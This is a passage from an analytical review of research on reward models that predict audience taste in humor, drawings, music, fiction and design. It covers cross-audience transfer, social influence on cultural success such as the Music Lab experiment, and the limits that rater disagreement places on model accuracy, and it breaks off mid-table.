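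If the result is real, the judge had a consistent taste opposite to that of all three audiences. The result could also be an artifact. For instance, answers that named no winner may have counted as errors, or the judge may have favored the first joke in data where the winner usually came second. The paper doesn't explain the scores. Language models did better than chance at judging *New Yorker* captions, so it would be surprising if they generally preferred the worse joke.

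In a larger experiment, language models agreed with people slightly more often than chance and with each other much more often. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a prompt with the funniest card they can find. The models were given 4,947 rounds from an online version in which a player had picked one card out of ten. They chose the player's card 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Any two models chose the same card 21% to 45% of the time.

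Some of this agreement came from a preference for certain subjects. Four of the five models chose cards about bodies and bodily fluids in 31% to 40% of their answers, compared with 21% for the players, and all five chose political cards less often than players did. An LLM judge therefore isn't a neutral substitute for an audience. Training on the players' choices helped only a little. A model trained this way matched 19.8% of picks, compared with 19.1% for always choosing the most popular card. All of these methods failed to predict most individual picks.

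### The humor competition

The MWAHAHA competition, which Tikhonov and Ivanov entered, tested their model with new raters. Each joke had to respond to a news headline or include two words that rarely appear together, which made it hard to copy jokes from the web (SemEval's *MWAHAHA*, 2025). Judges saw two jokes written for the same prompt and chose the funnier one. According to the MWAHAHA results page, the judges were internet volunteers and paid workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies.

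Tikhonov and Ivanov wanted to adjust their model using votes from the competition's trial phase, but the organizers' procedure didn't allow it. Instead, they used the Humor Arena votes as a stand-in for the unknown judges, and kept the same 17 features in all three languages. Their first-place finishes in English and Chinese look like strong evidence against the one-audience view, since a model of one website's visitors apparently picked jokes that the unknown judges enjoyed.

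The official leaderboard makes the result much less impressive. The organizers gave systems the same rank when they couldn't separate them statistically. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová et al., 2026) reports that nine systems tied for first place in English and eight in Chinese. One of them was the organizers' own baseline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts. In English, the baseline was rated 1081 and Tikhonov and Ivanov's system 1041. On the usual Elo scale, a 40-point gap means the baseline's joke would win about 56% of the time. Tikhonov and Ivanov's system was ahead of the baseline in Chinese, 1081 to 1053, but behind it in Spanish, 1091 to 1140. The organizers' paper, *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo et al., 2026), concludes that most of the elaborate systems barely improved on the baseline, if at all.

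Šuppa and colleagues also generated many candidates and submitted one, but instead of learning from votes, they had a language model pick the winner using a list of criteria from humor theory. Their system was rated 1045 in both English and Chinese and 1182 in Spanish, so it did about as well as Tikhonov and Ivanov's in English, somewhat worse in Chinese and better in Spanish. The two teams used different models and prompts to write their jokes, which could hide a real benefit from the votes.

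A better test would have entered a randomly chosen joke from Tikhonov and Ivanov's 50 candidates alongside the one their model selected. Without that comparison, the ranking shows that modern language models can write jokes that people like about as much as the baseline's, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the competition's judges shared the taste of Humor Arena visitors.

### New raters for drawings and songs

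Researchers have run better-controlled tests outside humor. In *Lines Are Ideas*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score the creativity of drawings that people had made from a few starting lines. Fifty trained annotators had rated 11,075 abstract drawings. The researchers measured the correlation between the model's ranking and the raters' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

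| Drawings and raters | Number of drawings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, original raters | about 2,200 | 0.87 |
| Abstract, three new raters | 670 | 0.79 |
| Abstract, six new raters | 722 | 0.72 |
| Objects, three new raters | 679 | 0.55 |

The model lost some accuracy when the raters changed, but kept most of it. Some older models lost almost no accuracy with the first group of new raters. AuDrA, a system for scoring drawings, fell from 0.80 to 0.78, and a standard image-recognition network rose from 0.78 to 0.80.

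The six new raters agreed with one another about as closely as the original 50 did, so noise probably doesn't explain the model's lower correlation with them. Perhaps they shared a slightly different idea of creativity. But the starting lines for those drawings were missing, and the model received a blank image in their place, which may have lowered the correlation just as much.

The correlation dropped more when the drawings changed as well as the raters. Chen and colleagues removed the part of the model that checks whether a drawing still makes sense, so it mainly scored how far the drawing departed from its starting lines. Its scores still correlated with ratings at 0.86 for the original raters and 0.78 for the first new group, but the correlation fell to −0.25 on drawings of objects. A shortcut that works for two groups of raters can fail badly on another kind of work. The same problem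 could affect the joke datasets, where the raters and jokes changed together.

The drawing result may not apply to comedy. Trained raters scored creativity on a five-point scale, which is a more deliberate response than laughing, and the training probably made their ratings more alike.

The judges in the song test were less uniform. *MuseCritic* (Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on experts' ratings of 2,199 machine-made songs for qualities such as memorability and natural phrasing, then tested it on 733 pairs from Music Arena, where people choose between two songs. The model picked the preferred song 71.4% of the time. Five other models built to rate music or audio scored between 67.5% and 71.2%, and Qwen3-Omni, an open model used as an untrained judge, scored 53.8%. The differences among the top trained models are too small to matter. Part of the large gap between them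 and Qwen3-Omni may come from the scoring, which counted a tie as an error.

The model therefore learned something from the experts' ratings that also applied to other listeners. It was less accurate on Music Arena than on the experts' ratings, where its scores put roughly 86% of song pairs in the same order as the experts' averages. Some loss was inevitable because the songs came from different AI systems and a single choice is noisier than an average of several experts' ratings.

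It is less clear that musical taste transferred. Machine-made songs can have garbled vocals or become incoherent halfway through, and hardly anyone enjoys that. Audiobox Aesthetics, a model for judging audio of all kinds, reached 68.5% on the same pairs. This suggests that much of the task was identifying the better-made song, which a model could do without having learned whether a listener prefers folk or metal.

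### Experts and ordinary readers

The one-audience view is best supported when two groups judge the same kind of work and reach opposite verdicts. Porter and Machery's 2024 poetry experiment is often cited in its favor. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare* reports that 1,634 people each read five poems by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style. Many preferred the chatbot's poems. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, adds that participants did slightly worse than chance at identifying ChatGPT's poems, and that the questions about liking came from a separate experiment.

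Davis's title gives his own opinion of the poems. He is one reader and a computer scientist, so his disagreement with the participants doesn't measure expert taste. The experiment shows that ordinary readers may prefer imitations to poems that critics have admired for centuries, but no panel of experts read the same texts.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked writers trained in American master of fine arts (MFA) programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. They gave AI models from 2024 the same assignment. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

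When the AI models worked only from instructions and examples, the MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers mean a preference for the human writing, so they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. The general readers' odds ratio was 1.82, so they chose the AI passage about 57% of the time. A reward model that accurately learned the general readers' choices would therefore have scored the AI passages higher, and the trained readers would have disagreed with its ranking in almost three cases out of four.

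The disagreement shrank when the researchers trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works. Both groups then preferred the AI passages, the MFA-trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The researchers attribute part of the earlier disagreement to clichés and other signs of machine writing, which put off the MFA-trained readers much more than the general readers. The training removed most of these signs. How well a reward model trained on one audience predicts another's preferences may therefore depend on whether the works it compares contain features the two audiences judge differently.

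The MFA-trained readers had also written the human passages in the study. Nobody judged their own work, but the readers may have favored the kind of prose their programs teach. Critics or editors might have judged differently.

The general readers hardly shared a taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the quality of the prompted passages, agreement was 0.08 among the general readers and 0.41 among the MFA-trained readers. After ChatGPT received extra training, the figures were 0.12 and 0.67. A reward model trained on the general readers' judgments would learn a slight average preference, and many of those readers would disagree with its scores.

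### What transfers between audiences

A reward model can predict the preferences of people other than its raters, so the strict version of the one-audience view is false. Experts' song ratings helped predict other people's choices, and the drawing model kept most of its accuracy with new raters. Even for jokes, a model trained on the assessors' votes predicted 72% of Reddit preferences.

A weaker version of this claim fits the evidence better. Tikhonov and Ivanov found that some features, such as a clear punchline and a twist on expectations, mattered in all their datasets, while others seemed to matter only to particular communities. A model may therefore learn some basic requirements that most people share, along with one group's preferences among the works that meet them. Other audiences could use such a model to discard jokes with no punchline or songs with broken vocals, but it would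 help them much less in choosing among good drafts. None of these studies tested this directly. Researchers could do so by having several audiences rate the same works, then checking whether a model trained on one audience's ratings fails to predict the others' preferences mainly between works of similar quality.

They would also have to decide what an audience is. The evidence is mixed on whether the obvious divisions of age, sex and nationality match differences in taste. *Humor in Word Embeddings* (2019) sorted people into five groups based only on which individual words they found funny, and some of the groups differed in age or gender. Fettach and colleagues compared demographic groups among 824 players and found no sign that language models matched one group's humor much better than another's, though they had too few players to detect small differences. Even if a model were equally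 accurate for two groups, their tastes could still differ, since it could miss each group's favorite jokes equally often for different reasons.

If differences in taste don't follow demographic lines, recruiting a demographically balanced panel won't make a reward model neutral. Its scores will still favor the tastes that are most common or most consistent on the panel. Anyone who wants to predict another audience's reaction has to collect at least some ratings from that audience, if only to measure how far off the existing model is.

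## The case that audience response cannot be predicted from the work

Even ratings from the right audience may not predict how that audience will receive a new work. Suppose a reward model could accurately predict how much each person in a country would enjoy a new comedy if they watched it alone. According to the most skeptical of the three views, the model still couldn't forecast whether the comedy would succeed. People choose partly by what others seem to like, and timing and luck affect which works they notice.

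### "Nobody knows anything"

The screenwriter William Goldman gave this view its slogan in his 1983 book *Adventures in the Screen Trade*, where he wrote that "nobody knows anything" about which films will appeal to the public. His next sentences, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *‘Nobody Knows Anything’; Yep, He’s Still Got That Right* (1991), are milder. He says that nobody knows "for a certainty" what will work, and that every film is a guess and, with luck, "an educated one". The article gives the example of John Hughes's *Home Alone*, which had taken $281 million for 20th Century Fox, and his follow-up for the same studio, *Dutch*, which flopped immediately.

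People remember surprises like these better than the many films that did about as well as expected, so a fairer test needs a large sample. *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry* (De Vany and Walls, 1999) analyzed 2,015 films released between 1984 and 1996. In early-1980s prices, the average film took $17 million at the box office, but the median film took $6.9 million. A few enormous hits raised the average, and 71% of films fell below it. The median film lost $3.8 million in its theatrical run.

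Statisticians say that such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme results are rare but not nearly as rare as they would be under the familiar bell curve. For films that took at least $40 million, De Vany and Walls estimated the chance of taking more than x million dollars as:

P(revenue > x) = (40 / x)^1.91

By this formula, a film that has reached $40 million has a 27% chance of reaching $80 million, and a film that has reached $200 million has the same chance of reaching $400 million, so hits have no typical size. If the exponent is below 2, the variance is infinite. The spread in a sample of films then keeps growing as more films are added, because eventually one earns far more than the rest. A forecaster can estimate average revenue but can't put a reliable margin of error around it. De Vany and Walls conclude that revenue forecasts have "zero precision".

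That conclusion is too strong. The exponent is close to the threshold of 2, and for films without stars it was 2.26, which implies a finite variance. If 200 films in the sample passed $40 million, the standard error would be about 0.14, too large to show that the true exponent is below 2. The infinite variance also applies only to revenue in dollars. The spread is finite for a forecaster who tries to get within a factor of two. De Vany and Walls themselves found that some facts known before release help predict a hit, defined as a film that takes at least $50 million. A star raised the chance by about 13 percentage points, and an extra $10 million in budget raised it by about 4.

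More importantly, a heavy tail doesn't show that success is unpredictable. Small differences in quality could cause huge differences in revenue, since everyone can see the best film for about the price of an average one. Revenue would then be very unequal, but anyone who could measure quality could predict it. To find out whether luck matters, researchers would have to rerun history and see whether the same works succeeded again.

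### The Music Lab experiment

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this on a small scale with a website called Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website popular with American teenagers and young adults, and offered them 48 songs by little-known bands. A college radio DJ and a music editor checked the list and recognized none of the bands. Participants could listen to any song, rate it from one to five stars and download it for free.

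The website assigned each person at random to one of nine groups. One group, the independent condition, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups were "worlds", where people also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, and each had about 700 people.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order, and people in the eight worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the most downloaded song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the second run, the songs in those worlds appeared in order of downloads. The chance of listening to the most downloaded song rose to almost 50%, and the chance for a song of average popularity fell to about 5%.

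Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if one song gets them all. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that in the first run, the coefficient was 0.24 in the independent condition and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. In the second run, it was 0.19 in the independent condition and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds. Popular songs therefore became more popular when people could see what others had chosen, a process known as cumulative advantage.

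The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between pairs of worlds. For example, if a song had 6% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference was four percentage points. Some differences would arise by chance even if nobody influenced anyone, so the researchers split the independent condition into random halves and compared those. In both runs, the worlds differed from each other more than the halves did. The songs were the same and the groups of people were interchangeable, so the extra differences must have come from people reacting to earlier choices. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second run, though this increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

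The songs' appeal still affected their success. The researchers measured appeal by downloads in the independent condition, where listeners could not see what others had chosen. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Averaging across worlds also removed much of the luck. A song's average rank across the eight worlds of the first run correlated at 0.93 with its average rank in the second. But a song released in real life gets only one world, so its luck is not averaged out.

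### How far private taste predicts success

Salganik and Watts repeated the second run with 2,930 new participants, who were older and more international, in two worlds and an independent condition. Success was again more unequal and less predictable when people saw download counts. The effect on unpredictability seemed smaller than before, perhaps because the new participants listened to about twice as many songs and were less likely to overlook a good one. The two groups also had different tastes. Their downloads in the independent conditions correlated at only 0.37, which fits the view that ratings capture one audience's taste.

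The researchers then asked how well an executive could forecast each song's share of downloads in a world. An executive with no information would predict an equal share for every song. The table shows how much the executive could improve on that forecast with market research on private taste (the same group's independent condition) or with sales figures from another market (a world from the other group).

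| Information used for the forecast | Reduction in error, original participants (second run) | Reduction in error, new participants |
|---|---|---|
| Private taste of the same group | 16% | 38% |
| Success in a world of the other group | 2% | −3% |

The 16% figure is the best support for the claim that even a perfect model of private taste would forecast poorly, but it probably understates what such a model could do. The forecast assumed that each song would keep its share from the independent condition, even though the leaders pull further ahead when listeners can see download counts. An executive who knew this could predict larger shares for the most appealing songs. The measure also penalizes a forecast that ranks the songs correctly but misjudges the gaps between them, whereas a reward model often only needs to get the order right.

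The markets were also small, with about 1,000 downloads per world in the second run, or 21 per song, so chance made some error inevitable. But a rough calculation suggests that chance would account for only about 0.2 on the researchers' scale, compared with the error of 0.65 that remained after they accounted for private taste. Social influence probably explains much of the rest.

### False rankings

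*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested whether false popularity can create real success. It inverted a music market's download rankings, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Among the 12,207 participants, most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

Van de Rijt offers a possible explanation in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. Many people may choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. Their choices make the better option more popular, which gives others a reason to choose it too, until it takes the lead. Cumulative advantage can therefore favor quality, but only after enough people have tried a work for themselves.

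### Predicting what spreads on Twitter

Music Lab was artificial, so it can't show how much luck matters in ordinary life. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) used real data, 852 million tweets from February 2015, to look for a limit on how accurately a model can predict the number of times people will retweet a link. It measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. If a model knew everything relevant about a post and its author, the variation it failed to explain would be due to luck.

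Information about the content alone explained less than 5% of the variation. Basic facts about the person who posted the link, such as their number of followers, explained almost 20%. The best model, which also used how often people had retweeted that person in the past, explained 48% on the posts with the most complete data. The poster's past success alone explained nearly as much as all the information combined.

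The content result is weaker evidence against reward models than it looks. Martin and colleagues described content by features such as the website, the time of posting and the topic, and did not use a model to rate whether an article was funny or moving. They did include how often people had retweeted the same link before, which should reflect some of its appeal, and R² still stayed below 5%. But they compared posts by people with a hundred followers to posts by celebrities with tens of millions. Differences in reach that large would hide the effect of content even if followers always preferred the better of two links. They also acknowledge that R² depends heavily on a few huge successes.

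To estimate how much of the unexplained variation was luck, they simulated posts spreading like a disease through a network of 7 million people. When all posts were equally appealing, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could explain 93% of the variation. When appeal varied by just 15% around its average, the limit fell to 60%, because the more contagious posts sometimes spread very widely and sometimes died out early. Errors in judging appeal lowered the limit further. *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents* (Ormerod and Evans, 2011) reports a separate simulation in which 32% to 46% of the variation could be explained in advance, depending on the type of network. These limits depend on how the simulated people behave, so they show that a low limit is possible but don't establish the limit for films or jokes.

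*Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng et al., 2014) reports more optimistic results. The researchers predicted well whether a photo reshared on Facebook would continue to spread, and their forecasts improved as they saw more of the early reshares. When the same photo spread from several starting points, the number of reshares varied greatly, but they could still predict which starting point would lead to the most.

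A forecast based on early reshares already includes much of the luck, so this success doesn't refute the skeptics. Martin and colleagues call the method "peeking" and compare it to predicting a film's total revenue after its opening weekend. Such a forecast can help a studio decide where to spend its advertising money, but a reward model choosing among unpublished drafts has no early sales data. The Facebook result also supports the skeptics on one point, since the same photo could spread widely from one starting point and hardly at all from another.

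### Does the argument work?

The skeptical argument has five steps:

1. People choose works partly by what others seem to like.
2. Early leads therefore tend to grow, even if they began by chance.
3. The same work can therefore succeed or fail with the same audience.
4. So nobody can reliably forecast success from the work alone.
5. So a reward model can't learn how an audience will respond.

Music Lab is strong evidence that people follow others' choices and that early leads grow, because the experiment randomized who saw the download counts. The strength of this influence outside the experiment is uncertain. Salganik and colleagues expect it to be stronger in real markets, where advertising, critics and the media add to it. But more than half of their participants listened to at most one song, and people who try more works for themselves may be less influenced by others' choices.

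Most songs in the experiment could either succeed or fail, but this was much less true of the best and worst. Forecasts based on the work alone can therefore be better than guesses without being reliable. A model that identified the least appealing tenth of a studio's scripts could save the studio a lot of money, even if it could not predict which of the others would be a hit like *Home Alone*.

The last step doesn't follow, because "respond" can mean either buying tickets to a comedy or laughing at it. Music Lab's download counts strongly affected which songs people tried but apparently had much less effect on how much they liked them. In the second run, the average rating was 3.31 stars when people saw the counts and 3.22 when they didn't. After listening to a song, people downloaded it 40% of the time with the counts and 38% without. The difference in downloads was larger in the replication,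 at 19% with the counts and 14% without. Some of these increases may have come from the counts leading people to better songs.

These averages could hide larger effects on particular songs. The participants also listened at a computer, whereas people in a theater hear each other laugh, so the crowd might change how funny a joke feels as well as who comes to hear it. The independent condition still suggests that amusement can be measured, since choices that people made without seeing anyone else's predicted which songs would rarely fail.

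### Why sales are a poor yardstick

The skeptical argument mainly threatens the real-audience test, one of the four tests of validity. Suppose people who watched two comedies without knowing anyone else's opinion would prefer the first, but the first would sell more tickets in only seven out of ten reruns of history. Judged by ticket sales, a reward model that measured private enjoyment perfectly would appear to be wrong in the other three. Sales figures can therefore make a valid reward model look worse than one that uses only a film's budget, which matters when judging test screenings or hit-prediction models by the box office.

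The new-works and new-raters tests are safer as long as raters judge separately and don't see each other's scores. The felt-response test is safe for people who watch or read alone, but less safe for people watching together.

Many reward models, however, learn from ratings that people did not give independently. Reddit usually shows how many votes a post has and moves popular posts up the page, much like the second run of Music Lab. LitBench's timing rule prevents a head start, but a story that got a few lucky votes in its first hour could still have stayed ahead. In some of the 22% of pairs where LitBench's reward model disagreed with the votes, the better story may therefore have lost. If certain kinds of story tend to attract early votes, the model may also have learned to predict some of the effects of those votes.

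A website could run a fairer real-audience test by hiding popularity counts, choosing at random which works each visitor sees, and recording what people finish or share. To include social influence, it could show each of several separate groups only its own counts, as Music Lab did, and compare the reward model's scores with each work's average success across the groups.

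## How much of people's taste is shared

Even if a website hid its popularity counts, visitors would still disagree about which of its jokes are funny. If they disagree because their tastes differ, no single score can serve all of them, but one good reward model might if they largely share a taste and answer inconsistently. We can't tell which explanation is right from how often people disagree, because either cause can produce the same amount of disagreement.

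### What goes into a rating

Psychologists who study taste break a rating into four parts:

rating = the work's average + the rater's leniency + the rater's personal taste + noise

Suppose a pun averages 5 out of 10. Ana rates most jokes a point higher than other people do, and her liking for puns adds two more points. She is tired, which lowers her rating by a point, so she gives the pun a 7. The pun's average reflects shared taste. Ana's leniency raises all her ratings equally, so it doesn't affect which of two jokes she prefers. Noise, such as the effect of her tiredness, is whatever would change if she rated the pun again. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* likewise treats a rating as a random draw from the answers a person might have given.

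Ana rated the pun 7, one point above the 6 that its average and her leniency would predict. This one rating isn't enough to tell how much of the extra point is personal taste and how much is noise. Asking Ana again a month later would help, because she will probably still like puns but may no longer be tired. Asking more people wouldn't, since each of them adds their own taste and noise.

Separating personal taste from noise requires people to rate the same things more than once. Suppose that, leaving leniency aside, shared taste accounts for 25% of the variation in ratings, personal taste for 25% and noise for 50%. Two people's ratings would correlate at 0.25, because they have only shared taste in common, while one person's ratings on two occasions would correlate at 0.50. If shared taste still accounted for 25% but noise accounted for all the rest, both correlations would be 0.25. Studies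 such as *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* therefore collect ratings in two sessions.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* shows that how much people agree can depend heavily on which trait they are judging. When people rated the gender of unfamiliar faces, their ratings correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other people's. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Dividing the second figure in each pair by the first gives a rough estimate of how much of people's stable judgment is shared, about 91% for gender and 60% for dominance. People may have remembered some of their first answers, which would make personal taste look larger than it is.

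### Faces, voices and paintings

The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp developed the beholder index, which measures how much of the stable variation in ratings comes from personal taste. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that he found only about half of the stable variation in ratings of facial attractiveness was shared. The paper's own study found less agreement about voices, with preferences for both singing and speaking voices highly personal on every measure it used. But a voice is only one part of a song, so people may agree more about music than about singers.

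Hönekopp's result also depended on how varied the faces were. Suppose shared and personal taste each contribute a variance of 1 to the ratings of a mixed batch of good and bad jokes, so half of the stable variation is shared. If an editor removes the bad jokes, the average ratings of the remaining jokes differ less, and the shared variance might fall to 0.25. The personal variance is still 1, so only 20% of the stable variation (0.25 out of 1.25) is now shared. Choosing among polished drafts is like choosing among the remaining jokes. The same effect may partly explain why the best caption model did so much worse on captions of similar rank.

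People also seem to agree less about abstract art than about pictures of recognizable scenes. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) used 477 paintings, half of them abstract, that five people had rated for beauty and for how much they liked them. The researchers trained one model on one person's ratings and another on the average of the other four people's, then tested both on paintings left out of the training data.

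For liking abstract paintings, the model's predictions correlated with a person's ratings at 0.27 when it had learned from that person and at 0.20 when it had learned from the others. A simpler model, which used 11 features such as brightness and symmetry, scored 0.21 and 0.02. The stronger model's 0.20 shows that other people's ratings contain some information about which abstract paintings a person will like, so the simpler model's 0.02 does not prove that this taste is entirely personal. For the beauty of representational paintings, learning from the other four people's average ratings gave better predictions than learning from the person's own (0.39 against 0.34), probably because averaging removes noise. These figures are rough because there were only five raters.

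### The accuracy ceiling

Disagreement limits how accurate any reward model can be. Suppose 65% of people prefer joke A to joke B. A single score has to give everyone the same answer, so the best a model can do is score A higher, and it will then be right about 65% of individual votes. Two people chosen at random agree if they both prefer A or both prefer B:

0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545

If 65% of people prefer joke A to joke B, two people chosen at random agree only 54.5% of the time, barely more often than by chance. But the majority's choice is easy to predict, because joke A wins 99.9% of the time when 101 people vote. The table shows the accuracy ceiling for different numbers of votes, assuming that every pair of jokes divides people 65 to 35.

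| Votes behind each label | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 25 | 94% |
| 101 | 99.9% |

The jokes, the people and the model are the same in every row. An accuracy of 70% would be impossible in the first row, close to the best possible in the second and poor in the last. A published accuracy therefore means little without the number of votes behind each label.

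Disagreement among readers could explain much of the LitBench model's drop from 78% on Reddit votes to 56% with hired readers, if the 56% figure counts individual choices. Suppose 65% of readers prefer the more popular story in each pair. A model that picks the more popular story 78% of the time would then match a single reader's choice only 58% of the time (0.78 × 0.65 + 0.22 × 0.35), so its 78% accuracy is not the share of readers who would agree with it. Much of the drop could therefore have happened even if the hired readers had exactly the same mix of tastes as Reddit users.

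Real ratings show the same contrast between crowds and individuals. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* repeatedly split people who had rated the beauty of a standard set of images into two random halves. The halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976, but one person's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40. A model could therefore predict the average rating almost perfectly and still poorly predict what a particular person finds beautiful.

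Averages also hide how divisive a work is. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli, 2024) found that some sets of images divided people much more than other sets with the same average beauty. New participants could estimate their own average rating for a set but not how much their ratings varied within it. A joke that half the audience loves and half hates can get the same average as one that everyone finds mildly amusing. A single score doesn't distinguish the two, though a comedy club might want the first and a bank's customer service chatbot the second.

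### How good is one designer?

A good model can look bad if the ceiling on its accuracy is calculated wrongly. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked two groups of five professional designers to compare AI-generated posters, logos and other graphic designs on nine criteria, including typography and color harmony. On average, two designers agreed on about 58% of pairs. The best of nine existing AI systems matched the majority choice of five designers 54.3% of the time, and a small model trained on the designers' choices matched it 61.1% of the time.

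Zhu and colleagues compare that 61.1% with a ceiling of 74.1%, which they describe as one designer's accuracy at predicting the majority vote of the other four. But their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority. When the vote is 3 to 2, it counts the designers as right 60% of the time, although each of the three in the majority faces an even split among the other four, and each of the two in the minority disagrees with three of the other four. Designers who flipped coins would score 69% by this formula instead of 50%.

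The five designers all agreed on 17% of pairs, split 4 to 1 on 36% and split 3 to 2 on 47%. When each designer's choice is compared with the majority of the other four, counting an even split as half right, the designers' accuracy is about 60%. The trained model was therefore about as good as a designer at predicting the other designers' choices. It appears 13 points worse only if each designer's own vote is included in the majority.

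The model may still have room to improve, because a designer's choices include personal taste and noise that a model doesn't have to copy. If designers split in the same proportion on every pair, 58% agreement would imply a split of about 70 to 30, and a single score that always favored the more popular option would match the majority of five designers on about 83% of pairs.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the designers belonged to factions with incompatible tastes, which can produce cyclic majorities (A over B, B over C, C over A). Random voters would produce a cycle for 21% of the prompts, but the designers did so for only 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. The researchers conclude that the designers shared a weak order of preference and that the rest was noise particular to each rater. The test can't establish this, because two factions with exactly opposite rankings wouldn't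 produce cycles, since the larger one would always win. The designers also judged each pair only once, so some of the apparent noise may be personal taste.

### How much people agree about jokes

Agreement about jokes can be close to chance. In *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), three students chose the funnier of two AI-written jokes in 60 pairs. All three agreed on 19 pairs, or 31.7%. Coin flips would produce unanimous votes on 25% of pairs, and with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. Since two of the three students agreed on each of the other 41 pairs, any two students agreed on about 54% of pairs on average, almost the same as in the 65–35 split example. Ajayi and Mitra had chosen these students from 12 candidates partly because they agreed with each other in a trial, so people chosen at random might agree even less.

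*HumorRank* seems to show better agreement among three people who judged 90 pairs, but its score of 0.416 is no evidence that they agreed more than chance. The scale is meant to run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The researchers recorded each vote as the name of the AI model that wrote the winning joke, and the formula estimates chance agreement from how often each name appears. If nine models won equally often, the formula would put chance agreement at one pair in nine. But only two models compete in each pair, so people flipping coins would agree half the time and score (0.50 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.44.

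The next table compares the HumorGen students with the designers and with three older datasets that Zhu and colleagues analyzed in the same way as their own. The last column gives the highest possible accuracy at predicting individual votes if every pair is equally divisive. This ceiling is lower if some pairs divide people more than others.

| What people judged | How often two people agree | Highest possible accuracy on individual votes |
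|---|---|---|
| AI-written jokes (HumorGen) | 54% | 65% |
| Kinds of sushi | 57% | 69% |
| AI-generated graphic designs (TASTE) | 58% | 69% |
| Popular films | 61% | 73% |
| AI-generated photo-style images | 65% | 77% |

A much larger dataset shows a similar pattern for humor. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) analyzed ratings that 11,067 people gave to 150 jokes in the public Jester collection. The crowd's average rating of each joke correlated at only 0.34 with one person's ratings, so it explained about 12% of the variation in them. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the average would correctly predict which of two jokes that person rated higher about 61% of the time. The other 88% of the variation is a mixture of personal taste and noise, and fully separating the two would require people to rate the same jokes more than once.

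People agree much more when the jokes differ more in quality. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, studied Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. They took answers that had received many, average or few votes on two Oogiri websites, and had four hired raters score each one from 0 to 4. The answers with many votes scored 2.56 on average, those with average votes 1.91, and those with few votes 1.23. Each rater saw only one type of answer to any prompt, so this order didn't come from comparing good and bad answers to the same prompt.

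Tikhonov and Ivanov's Humor Arena results also suggest substantial agreement. Their model predicted 77% of visitors' individual votes. A model that gives each joke the same score for everyone can't do better than always picking the more popular joke in each pair. So, unless some error inflated the result, an average of at least 77% of visitors must have preferred the more popular joke. The researchers left out visitors who called a tie, which makes agreement look higher than it was.

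Differences in people's taste don't explain every poor score a model gets. In the Oogiri study, three AI models' funniness ratings correlated with people's at only 0.17 to 0.27, which could be respectable for humor, since the Jester figures imply that two people's ratings correlate at only about 0.12. But people clearly agreed that answers taken from a completely different prompt weren't funny, rating them 0.68, while GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave them an average of 2.41, compared with 2.64 for the most popular answers.

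### Reward models for one person

If no single score can serve everyone, developers could use separate scores for each person. A reward model that accounts for Ana's taste for puns can predict her answers more accurately than any score shared by everyone, though it still can't predict the noise in them.

Higashi's method needs only a few ratings from each person. It uses everyone's ratings to place the works on eight shared dimensions, then estimates how much weight a new person gives to each. One version assumes that everyone prefers the same end of each dimension and that people differ only in how much each dimension matters to them. Another also allows people to prefer the opposite end, as when most people like realistic paintings and some like abstract ones. The table shows how strongly the first version's predictions correlated with a person's remaining ratings.

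| Works | Crowd's average only | With 20 of the person's ratings | With more of the person's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
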